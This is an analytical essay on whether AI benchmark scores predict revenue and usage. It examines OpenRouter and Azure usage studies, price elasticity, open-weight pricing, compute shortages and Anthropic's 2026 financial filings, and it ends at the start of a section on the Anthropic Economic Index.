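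*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates from about $20 billion in frontier AI revenue. Growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. With threefold annual growth, You and Bye find that revenue would reach that scale about six years after August 2026, but they say this isn't a reasonable forecast. They use it to show that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy.

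The forecasters at the AI Futures Project give such revenue extrapolations some weight but trust their capability model more. In an online discussion of the model, a reader asked Kokotajlo why, given that revenue is harder to game and has a clearer threshold, the size of the economy. Lifland replied that extrapolating OpenAI's revenue would give a different date from extrapolating the chip maker Nvidia's. He also thought it was a really bad assumption that revenue would follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because start-ups usually slow down as they grow. He argued that predicting how the trend will change requires thinking about capabilities, because no past start-up has grown to the size of the world economy and their record would imply that AI never will. Kokotajlo basically agreed, but he saw little difference in quality between extrapolating revenue and extrapolating METR's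 time horizon, and said he used something like a mix of both.

Lifland's point about slowdowns greatly affects the result. Josh You, replying to a critic of Schubert's essay, quoted an analysis of fast-growing software companies in which the growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Suppose the combined $131 billion is now growing threefold a year, or by 200%. Two projections fit that starting point equally well. If the rate continues, revenue reaches $100 trillion in about six years. If the rate instead falls by a third with each doubling, revenue passes $1 trillion in about two and a half years but takes about 37 years to reach $100 trillion.

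The critic, Yarrow Bouchard, objects that a trend can't support a forecast without what the physicist David Deutsch calls "a hard-to-vary account of what causes that trend". For example, extrapolating the speed of an accelerating car eventually takes it past the speed of light. AI revenue so far is compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow tools that make a lot of money without leading to human-level AI.

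Trends often hold for a while even when nobody can explain them, so this goes too far if taken strictly. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update asked for revenue run rates at the end of 2026, the reply was that straight-line projections gave $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but that it was hard to imagine Anthropic so far ahead with less computing power. Anthropic had $81 billion by the end of October and OpenAI $50 billion by the end of November, so the straight lines were a good guide over several months.

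Bouchard's objection is much stronger against forecasts that run for years. In the ECI model, better models bring in more revenue. That is a causal explanation, but it fails Deutsch's standard because the ratio can be anywhere from 9 to 34 points depending on the year and the company, and a forecaster can add whatever delay makes the curves fit.

You's reply to Bouchard is more modest than Schubert's argument. He thinks Anthropic's growth strongly suggests that transformative AI is coming soon but doesn't prove it. He also claims that this growth rules out AI being just another technology on the scale of the internet or smartphones, whose leading companies earn about $1 trillion a year. That seems premature, since revenue on the slowing curve above also passes $1 trillion but then takes decades to become a large part of the economy.

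Another participant in the discussion with Lifland suggested a test that doesn't depend on a date for transformative AI. Most companies find one successful product and don't keep improving it dramatically, so their growth fades. If AI developers' revenue still more than doubled each year once it reached around $100 billion, this would suggest new capabilities kept producing new successful products. OpenAI and Anthropic have together passed $100 billion, and their combined revenue has since grown at a rate of 2.4- to 3.8-fold a year. This growth meets the standard so far, but it covers only a few months, and customers who are still adopting the coding agents of early 2026 could account for much of it.

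## Do models that score higher attract more use?

Comparing models on sale in the same month avoids the false match between two series that both rise over time. Suppose the use of model m in month t follows

log q(m, t) = M(t) + βs(m) − ε log p(m) + u(m)

where q is the number of tokens, s is the model's benchmark score and p is its price. M(t) covers everything that raises demand for all models at once, such as more firms trying AI, and u(m) covers whatever else draws customers to this one. Subtracting model B from model A in the same month gives

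log(q_A/q_B) = β(s_A − s_B) − ε log(p_A/p_B) + (u_A − u_B)

M(t) has dropped out, so general growth can no longer look like an effect of better scores.

Price becomes a problem instead, because better models usually cost more. Suppose a higher score would bring a model ten times as much use as its rival at equal prices, but its higher price cuts that use to a tenth. The two models then get equal use, and the score seems not to matter. The last term includes brand, trust and distribution. A coding tool may offer one model by default, or a company's lawyers may have approved only one supplier. If well-known developers also have the highest scores, the effect of brand will look like an effect of the scores in a simple comparison.

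### How much use goes to the best models

OpenRouter is well suited to comparing models' scores with their use because its customers can switch models easily. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's public usage figures with the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks. The paper has scores for about half of the models, which handled 87% of the tokens. It also uses Microsoft's records of which models firms ran on Azure, its cloud service, up to June 2025.

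In January 2025, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 30 out of 100. At the end of the year, it came from one that scored 44. Customers were moving to higher-scoring models, but mostly not to the highest-scoring ones. In December, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less, while the top model scored over 70.

The investor Tunguz found a similar gap in 2026. He counts a model as near the frontier if its score is within 10% of the highest score among popular models on OpenRouter that week. These models had about 17.5% of tokens in the three months starting in November 2025 and 14.6% in the three months ending in May 2026.

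Demand for high-scoring models depends on the task. In late 2025, the models used for programming had an average score of 51, weighted by tokens, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. The cost of a mistake could explain much of this. If a strong model costs $4 per task, a weak one costs 50 cents, and each failure costs a programmer $80 of work, the strong model pays for itself when its success rate is more than 4.4 percentage points higher. For a product description that costs 20 cents to correct, no difference in success rates could justify the extra $3.50. But customers paid only $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, where mistakes are expensive, so the cost of a mistake can't be the whole explanation.

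CodeSOTA (2026), a website that tracks benchmark results, describes the relation between benchmark rank and market share as "closer to anti-correlated". This doesn't mean customers avoid good models, because higher prices reduce the use of the best ones. The comparison also includes only models with recorded use and a published score, and weak models usually need low prices to attract any use, while strong models don't.

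Token counts also depend on how each model splits text into tokens, and OpenRouter warns that its rankings measure neither users nor spending.

A gap in use between two similar models can be hard to interpret. In daily OpenRouter data from January to April 2025, Fradkin (2025, *Demand for LLMs*) found that customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Gemini cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on Aider's coding benchmark (72.9%, compared with 60.4% for Claude without its reasoning mode). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, a stronger brand or a better fit with coding tools. But Gemini had been out for only a few weeks, and Google at first limited how much each developer could use it. By the middle of the year, Google's models accounted for just over 40% of OpenRouter's tokens.

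### What happens to older models

If customers simply bought the highest-scoring model at a given price, a better model would take use from every weaker rival. Fradkin and his colleagues tested this by plotting the use of leading models for 20 days before and after major releases.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of other companies' models hardly changed. Use later shifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular existing models dropped steeply after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Those two were probably also OpenAI models, since no others were widely used on Azure at the time.

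These switches are the best evidence that customers want better models. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 had the same developer and almost the same price, so most of the price and brand terms in the formula cancel out. But Claude 4 was also newer, and some customers upgrade regardless of benchmark scores. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases in which a successor scored no higher than the model it replaced.

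Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both grew quickly without visible losses for their rivals. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share within a week, helped by partnerships with coding tools and a free offer in one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that both models expanded the market. But new use on OpenRouter can also come from customers who previously bought directly from a developer, or from one large app that joins the same week. Grok Code Fast 1 was the only major release that caused an unusual jump in OpenRouter's total tokens.

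The share of Azure's customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these customers sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which looks more like testing alternatives than choosing the best model for each task. Fradkin had earlier found that popular coding apps on OpenRouter spread their use more evenly across models, but an app has many users, and each of them may stick to one model.

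Some customers keep an old model even when switching is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it seems, or that a firm may have built its software around the old model. People can also grow attached to how a model behaves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines the campaign to keep GPT-4o available, argues that the value people build up through long use may not carry over to a new version. Benchmarks can't measure that value because they test every model without any history with the user.

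*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak. This measure doesn't automatically favor large developers, because it compares each model with its own peak. Researchers could check whether models with a bigger lead in scores at release have longer lifespans, as they should if scores drive use.

### Who stays after a release

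Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter customers by the month they first used a model and counted how many used it again in each later month. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it five months later. Customers who started later were much less likely to stay.

The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. They think some customers have a task that no earlier model could do and build their work around the first model that can. If so, a loyal launch group would be a sign of a real advance in capability. GPT-4o mini also had one loyal group, the customers who joined at its July 2024 launch, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had none.

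The pattern has simpler explanations. People who try a model in its first month may be more committed or run larger projects. People who start using it later also have less time before a better model comes out, so they may stop using it sooner even if it suits them just as well.

Retention also depends on how the researchers count customers. A customer who sends one request a month counts as retained. One who leaves for a few months and returns is counted again, so retention can rise, as it did for some groups of DeepSeek users. A customer who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor counts as lost, although Anthropic has kept the business and the customer has chosen a better model.

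A model can retain few of its users and still be used heavily. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept few of its users, but its total use was about two thirds that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most used models on OpenRouter. Gemini cost $0.15 per million tokens, compared with $1.96 for Claude.

### How strongly use responds to price

Aubakirova and colleagues also plotted each model's total use against the average price customers paid, both on logarithmic scales. The trend line was almost flat, and a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They conclude that demand responds weakly to price.

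However, the line compares models of very different quality. Expensive models tend to be better, which attracts customers and offsets the effect of their price. The line could therefore be flat even if customers care a great deal about price.

Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model, so quality was nearly constant. They looked at the companies' daily token counts and prices, adjusting for speed and the length of text each could handle. The table shows how the answer depends on what is compared.

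| Study | What it compares | Extra use with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, whatever their quality | 0.5–0.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Open-weight models and their sellers on the same day | 6% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same open-weight model on the same day | 12% |

The last row corresponds to a price elasticity of 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Part of this response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically choose a cheaper seller. A seller that cuts its price also takes customers from others offering the same model, so total demand for AI should be less elastic. Demirer and colleagues infer that a general price cut would lower total spending in the short run. Over several years demand could respond much more, because firms need time to find new uses.

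Neither study measures how customers choose between different models of equal quality, which a comparison of benchmark scores requires. Without that measurement, nobody can say how much more use the best models would get if they cost the same as the others.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic grew so differently

OpenAI and Anthropic have had models with similar overall scores, but Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, while OpenAI's little more than doubled. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest ECI score at the end of 2025, just as Anthropic's surge began, so anyone using overall scores to predict which company would grow faster would have chosen OpenAI.

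Part of the difference comes from what customers use the models for. Programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, compared with 58% of OpenAI's late in the year. Anthropic was therefore better placed to benefit when coding agents became useful, an advantage that an overall score doesn't show.

Anthropic and OpenAI also charge differently. Most of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by use and so pay more for longer tasks, while a flat ChatGPT subscription costs the same regardless of task length. Equal improvements in the two companies' models can therefore produce very different revenue growth, even if customers value the improvements equally.

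Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) also found a difference between the companies. It identified every time a model set a record on one of 46 benchmarks, then compared the developer's average share of OpenRouter's tokens in the eight weeks before and the four weeks after. Anthropic's share was 49% higher on average after a record. OpenAI's was 17% higher on average, but the median change was a 2% fall, so a few large gains pulled up the average. Google's 4% rise was not statistically significant.

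These results can't separate the effect of a record from the effect of the launch that came with it, including marketing and any free offers. One release can also set records on many benchmarks, so Anthropic's 91 events aren't 91 independent tests. If a company's share is already rising, its average share will be higher after a record even if the record had no effect.

Claude may also have qualities that benchmarks don't measure. In June 2026 Anthropic had 32% of the tokens but 61% of the spending among customers of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. These customers paid nearly twice the average price per token for Claude, so they valued something about it, perhaps its brand. The differences in tasks and charging are easier to document and may explain much of the growth gap without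 any unmeasured qualities.

### Why open-weight models earn so little

By a common estimate, open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, or roughly five ECI points at the recent pace. Yet Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models accounted for almost 80% of the tokens used on OpenRouter and 96% of the revenue over a five-month period, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones.

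In that sample, customers used closed models four times as much as open ones and paid eight times as much per token, so price contributed more to the revenue gap than use did. The effect of price is even clearer on Vercel, where open-weight models had 29% of the tokens in June 2026, almost as many as Anthropic, but less than 4% of the spending.

Use of open-weight models has grown a great deal, at least on OpenRouter. In Demirer and colleagues' chart, open-weight models' share of tokens was 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. By mid-2026 it had reached 69% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. At the prices Nagle and Yue found, a 69% share of tokens would account for only about 22% of spending.

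The developers of these models receive still less, because much of the money goes to other companies that sell the same models. By December 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten sellers. A firm that runs one of these models on its own machines pays the developer nothing. A developer's low revenue is therefore poor evidence that its model is weak.

It is harder to explain why buyers pay more for a closed model than for an open-weight model with a similar score. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less after allowing for the Intelligence Index. They suggest that the index may leave out important abilities, or that buyers worry about privacy and customer support or prefer a familiar brand. Nagle writes in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models dominate "not necessarily because they're better".

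The programming example above suggests that paying more is often reasonable. When a failure costs $80, an advantage of five percentage points justifies paying eight times the price, and a model four months behind could easily be five points worse on difficult work. A firm without time to test every new model may also sensibly pay more for a supplier it trusts. Both reasons can apply without a large hidden difference in quality.

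Blind trials on customers' own work would help separate quality from reputation. If programmers still preferred the closed model's results without knowing which model produced them, brand could not be the reason. If the preference disappeared, customers would be paying the higher price because of trust, support or habit.

### Have any benchmarks been shown to predict use?

Researchers have not yet shown that any single benchmark predicts how much customers will use a model. Demirer and colleagues had 13 benchmark measures, but models that do well on one usually do well on the others. That makes it hard to tell whether customers respond to coding ability, scientific knowledge or something else that improves along with them.

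The combined index is more clearly related to price than to use. Each additional point is associated with a price about 4% higher, but the index alone accounts for only 10% of the variation in prices. Also including whether a model is open-weight, whether it can reason and how much text it can handle raises that share to 42%.

Any prediction of usage from benchmark scores would also have to account for who the customers are. In mid-2026, open-weight models had 69% of named tokens on OpenRouter and 29% of tokens on Vercel. Their scores are the same on both platforms, so scores alone can't predict both shares.

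A proper test would use only what people knew on the day of a release. Researchers could predict each new model's share two months later from its price and its developer's previous share, then check whether adding a benchmark score improves the predictions. Coding benchmarks would be the natural place to start, since programming makes up about half of OpenRouter's tokens and people using models for programming choose higher-scoring ones than users in any other category.

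## How far do compute shortages and restricted releases hide demand?

Revenue and token counts record what customers got, which can be less than what they wanted. Suppose a developer's chips can supply 130 units of use a month. In January customers want 90 units and get all of them. In June they want 180 but get only 130, so recorded use has grown by 44% while demand has doubled. The missing 50 units, called censored demand, appear in no sales figure, and an outsider who sees only the 130 can't tell whether customers wanted 140 or 500.

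If D is demand and K is capacity, recorded use is min(D, K). While D is above K, use grows only as fast as capacity, so a much better model released in June would not raise recorded use. The shortage also exaggerates later growth. If capacity reaches 200 in December and demand is 190, recorded use jumps by 46%, from about 130 to 190, although demand has risen by less than 6% since June. Anyone comparing these figures with benchmark scores would date the surge in demand to December rather than June.

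A developer can increase its capacity to serve customers without adding chips, either by making its models more efficient or by moving chips from research to customers. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing power (compute) in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company can therefore be short of chips for a year and a half and still grow very fast.

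### How developers ration

When customers want more than a developer can supply, the developer has to ration access. Different ways of rationing affect revenue and token counts differently.

Usage limits are the most visible way compute shortages hide demand. In late March 2026, Anthropic changed its session limits for Claude subscribers and temporarily doubled the allowance outside peak hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. In April, GitHub put new limits on its programming assistant, Copilot, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model. A subscriber who hits a limit has already paid, so the limit lowers the token count but not revenue, at least until the subscriber cancels. When a customer pays by use, a limit lowers both.

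Service can also get slower or fail. Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for nearly 23 hours. At the 99.99% typical of established cloud providers, it would have been down for 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Claude Opus 4.6 but switched to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. His spending moved from Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's, so a shortage at one developer distorts the combined total less than it distorts that developer's own figures.

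Higher prices drive away the buyers who value the product least, so revenue can rise while use stays flat. As Claude Code became popular in 2025, Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised the price of some, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% late that year and began asking smaller customers to sign up for three years instead of one. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* notes that large price rises are risky for frontier developers, which are competing for users. This helps explain why they also ration in other ways.

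A developer can steer people to a model that costs less to run by making it the default. In July 2026 Anthropic made Claude Opus 5 the default on two of its subscription plans. WVU's *From the AI Frontier (without the hype)* (2026), a West Virginia University newsletter that summarises press reports, suggests the aim was to save compute. But Opus 5 beat the more expensive Fable 5 on two benchmarks, so customers may have lost little.

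Some developers stop selling a product when compute is short. The Chinese company Moonshot paused subscriptions within 48 hours because demand for its Kimi K3 model had used up its chip capacity. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for programming and business products. Demand for Sora's videos then no longer appeared in OpenAI's figures, and later increases in capacity will not show how large it was.

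### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic was already short of compute in January 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that a surge of users over the previous three months had pushed the company's computing resources to their limit, according to Ferra.ru's *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025). By the end of that year, its executives saw compute running out again and began signing dozens of contracts for more.

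Anthropic ordered too little compute. In May 2026 Amodei told a developer conference that revenue and use had grown at an annualised 80-fold in the first quarter, while Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Director ejecutivo antropico dice que el crecimiento de 80 veces*. At 80-fold a year, use about triples in three months (3⁴ = 81), while at tenfold it rises 78%. After one quarter, use was therefore nearly 70% above plan.

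Amodei's figure measures what Anthropic sold, though it is often taken as a measure of demand. The company served about three times as much use as before despite the shortage, so demand must have grown at least that fast. The figure doesn't show how much faster it grew.

OpenAI was short of compute in the same months. Its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, while its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue.

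According to WVU, demand for Claude Fable 5, which had just returned to service, exceeded Anthropic's compute. From 20 July, the company halved the limits on its Max and Team Premium plans and moved Pro and Team Standard subscribers to pay-per-use billing after a one-time $100 credit. If WVU's summary is right, the change hid some demand but may have raised revenue, because people on the cheaper plans now paid for each token.

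The limits were still a problem in November. Patience cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these companies could have solved the problem by buying a bigger plan, so the 62% doesn't measure unmet demand. The gap between Claude and its rivals is better evidence of unmet demand, although Claude may have more heavy users, who hit limits more often.

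Part of the shortage was specific to Anthropic. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) describes reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not supplying the company with enough capacity because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic's shortage is therefore weak evidence about the industry's overall compute supply.

### Telling a shortage from weak demand

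A developer has a reason to blame slow sales on a lack of chips, since investors would worry less about a shortage than about weak demand. Evidence of a shortage is therefore more convincing when it comes from outside the company.

Chip rental prices are one source of evidence on hidden demand. Todd says they normally fall by about 30% a year as better chips arrive, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Hindustan Times cites an index from the data company Ornn on which the price of an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months that spring. Prices don't rise like that when computing power is sitting idle, so somebody wants more of it. However, developers also rent chips to train models, so high prices don't show that customers want more answers.

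Order backlogs have a similar weakness. A backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed and the seller hasn't yet fulfilled. Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to over $460 billion, according to Pichai. Some of its largest customers are AI developers, so the backlog is weaker evidence of a long queue of customers than it would be in most businesses. By the autumn, Anthropic alone had committed to spend $121.3 billion with Google's cloud, equal to about a quarter of that backlog. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns a large stake in Anthropic. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that some of the money Alphabet and Amazon invest in Anthropic comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

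Anthropic's orders reflect how much it expects to sell. By 10 November it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on compute at an annual rate of about $40 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that these contracts bind Anthropic while its customers can leave at any time. The orders are some evidence of future demand, because the people who signed them know more about Anthropic's sales than anyone outside does, but Anthropic would have placed the same orders if its forecast were wrong.

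Some of that capacity may never arrive. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for securing a lease, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that nobody has yet found.

When Pichai reported the backlog, he also said that Google Cloud's customers had used 45% more than they first committed to. That is a better sign of demand than the backlog, because customers who go beyond a contract are buying for work they have to do, whereas they may have signed the contract only for fear of missing out.

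The most direct test is whether use jumps when new chips start up. Suppose a developer serving 130 units a day gets enough chips for another 30. If use reaches 160 within days, customers were waiting, and if it stays near 130, they weren't. The chips should start up on a date unrelated to any model release, because a new model also attracts use. Construction delays could provide such dates. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium, and a delay caused by a shortage of electricians would be unrelated to the quality of Claude. But a researcher would need daily use figures and the date each batch of chips went into service, which developers rarely publish.

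### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and its run rate then rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October. A compute shortage would explain both the slowdown and the October rise if customers could not buy more over the summer and did so once capacity arrived.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the idea that a compute shortage slowed its growth. The company says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. But the same sentence was in the October version, whose figures ended with the quarter of 144% growth. To cause a slowdown, the shortage would have to have got worse.

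Compute spending provides a rough check. The second-quarter figure in the table comes from the ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, and the first-quarter figure comes from the half-year total of $8.95 billion.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute spending | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73B | 132% | $3.4B | | $1.39 |
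| Second quarter | $11.56B | 144% | $5.6B | 63% | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $16.96B | 47% | $9.9B | 78% | $1.71 |

Anthropic's revenue grew more than twice as fast as its compute spending in the second quarter, but more slowly than its compute spending in the third. At first sight, the third-quarter change counts against a worsening shortage, because Anthropic bought much more compute and earned less revenue per dollar spent on it.

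About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, though, was for short-term commitments. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this compute, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the premium was 50% and Anthropic had rented no short-term compute before, its capacity grew by about 48%, almost exactly as fast as its revenue. If the premium was smaller, or the second quarter's bill already included some short-term compute, capacity grew faster than revenue.

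The premium is evidence that chips were scarce, because owners of idle chips tend to rent them out cheaply when there are plenty. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to short-term compute, a separate issue from slower sales. It expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

But Anthropic also chooses how to divide its compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

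A lack of chips probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. If Anthropic's revenue had grown by another 144% in the third quarter, it would have reached $28.2 billion, $11.2 billion more than it did. At 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, those extra sales would have required about $1.7 billion of compute, a sixth of what Anthropic spent on compute that quarter. Even at twice that cost, Anthropic could have freed enough compute by doing less research. Perhaps it valued the research more, or couldn't move chips quickly enough at peak hours. Still, it would be strange for a company about to sell shares to give up $11 billion of sales to protect $2 billion or $3 billion of research compute.

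A pause in development is a weaker explanation. In September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. But a developer that pauses training frees up chips for its customers, so sales should suffer only later, when its next model comes out late. Anthropic also released two models that September, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Competition lowered prices. Anthropic estimated in the filing that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). With the same use but no price cuts, revenue would have grown by 52%, so the cuts account for about five of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell.

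Anthropic may also have lost customers to rivals. If many had left for OpenAI, OpenAI's revenue should have grown faster than Anthropic's, but both grew by about half in the quarter. Customers who moved to cheap open-weight models would be harder to spot, because they now pay so little.

Anthropic deliberately turned some business away. It has been trying to stop other developers from training their models on Claude's answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Customers who broke its usage policies accounted for 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, so losing all of them would have lowered the quarter's growth by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. Anthropic has not published how many it lost.

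The remaining possibility is saturation, meaning that most programmers who wanted a coding agent had one by the summer. Two growth figures in the filing do little to rule this out, because they compare September 2026 with September 2025 and so include the whole spring surge. Customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900, and existing business customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Both figures would be nearly as high if growth had stopped in August.

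October's 14% rise is better evidence against saturation, because a saturated market doesn't grow that much in a month. But it is only one month, and Anthropic warns investors that its run rate can fluctuate around the holidays and that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

The October figure doesn't prove that customers had been waiting for capacity either. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. Better efficiency lets the same chips serve more customers, and a lower price attracts more customers, so sales could have risen with or without a shortage.

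Anthropic has a contract for compute from Microsoft that starts in November, and expects the full capacity of its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in December. A jump in sales as those chips start up would suggest that customers had been waiting for capacity, but Anthropic also released a new model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, which could raise sales too.

On this evidence, a compute shortage probably held back some of Anthropic's third-quarter sales, but most of the slowdown looks like slower growth in demand. The filing is evidence of a shortage that was expensive to ease, but it isn't enough to estimate the sales Anthropic missed.

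### Models that few people may buy

Developers also hold models back for safety or security reasons, such as the risk that a model could help someone hack into computer systems. Researchers can still test such a model, so it can raise the benchmark frontier while earning very little revenue.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Todd wrote of its "dramatic cyber hacking capabilities", but Anthropic had not yet fully released it when he compared benchmarks with revenue that spring, so most of the revenue in his comparison came from weaker models.

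A restricted model adds very little to a company's total revenue. If 100 organisations had access to one and each spent $2 million a year on it (invented numbers), it would earn $200 million, about 0.4% of Anthropic's run rate in May. A high price makes up for only some of the missing customers. Todd says Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models, so it would still need a fifth of their use to bring in the same revenue.

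For a fair comparison with revenue, researchers should use the best score among models on general sale. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a constant three-month delay between testing and release keeps that score 3.5 points behind the frontier, but it rises just as fast. If the delay grows from nothing to three months over a year, the best model on sale improves by only 10.5 points while the frontier gains 14. Revenue would then seem less closely tied to capability because customers were waiting longer for new models.

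Restrictions matter less when they cover only some uses. In November Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos only to vetted organisations through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Ordinary programmers can buy Fable, so a test of everyday programming still roughly reflects the ability on sale, though a test of hacking skill may not.

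The effect of a single release is hard to find in company totals. GPT-6 Astra raised the ECI frontier in September 2026, but OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Limits on access could have contributed to the flat revenue, but so could a lack of compute, competition or lower prices. Outsiders can't separate these causes without revenue figures for each model.

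A model that leaves the market and then returns is a clearer case, because its benchmark scores are the same before and after. Claude Fable 5 returned in the summer of 2026 to more demand than Anthropic could serve, if WVU's newsletter is right. Weekly sales from before, during and after the interruption would show how much of that demand had moved to other models and how much had gone unmet.

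## What do records of individual tasks show?

Developers' records of conversations show what people use AI for, because they contain both the request and the answer. Revenue and token counts show only how much people use it. If rising benchmark scores reflect real ability, people should start giving new models work that older ones couldn't do, or get better results on work they already used AI for.

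Since early 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index. The index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into nearly 20,000 tasks.

### From a conversation to a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with examples such as a user who pastes in a Python script that gives an error, asks for help, and then reports a different error. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, uses Claude to process such conversations so that no employee has to read them.

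Clio first draws a random sample of conversations and tries to leave out those unrelated to any job. Claude then looks for the O*NET task that best fits each conversation. The full list is too long to choose from at once, so Clio arranges the tasks in a tree. Claude picks a broad branch, then narrower ones until it reaches a single task. For the Python script, that task would probably be modifying software to correct errors. O*NET links it to programming occupations, which are part of the larger group of computer and mathematical occupations.

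Claude also labels how the user worked with it. The Python conversation is a "feedback loop", because the user keeps passing on errors until the script works. The index counts feedback loops and simple delegation as automation, and it counts learning, checking one's own work and refining a draft with Claude as augmentation. Finally, Clio adds up the labels, so the researchers see only totals, and drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts.

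The labels describe the task and not the person. Someone who asks how to make an omelette may count towards a cook's tasks.

In API data, each record is one prompt and its response, because requests aren't linked to earlier ones. An agent that calls the model ten times to find one fault can therefore produce ten records, possibly with different task labels, while a chat with ten rounds produces only one.

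### Six editions

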